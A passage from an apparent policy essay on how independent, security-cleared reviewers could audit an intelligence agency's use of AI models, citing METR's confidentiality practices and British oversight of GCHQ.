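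A reviewer can do most of the checking without learning what the agency is keeping secret. Login dates, staff names and token counts show whether the agency kept to its limits, and the reviewer can check a target against the agreed list without knowing why it is there. When the contents of the records matter, a cleared reviewer can read them inside the agency's building and take no copies. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors already have secure facilities, although a centre that the NSA sponsors shouldn't review the NSA.

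Private evaluators already limit who knows confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The same principle applies to government secrets, though they would need stronger protection.

Britain already uses outside review for intelligence work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors have been reading GCHQ's records since 2017, and there is no public case of their reports exposing a source. The inspectors are independent of the agency but hold security clearances, and a reviewer of model access would need roughly the same independence and clearance.

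The public would still learn little, perhaps only the number of breaches, whether the agency had corrected them and how much the reviewer was unable to see. As with METR's report on Anthropic, readers would have to trust a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. They would have more reason to trust it if the agency could not choose or dismiss the reviewer. The end date and the reviewer's name could be public from the start, like the rules on use, because neither would identify a source or a target.
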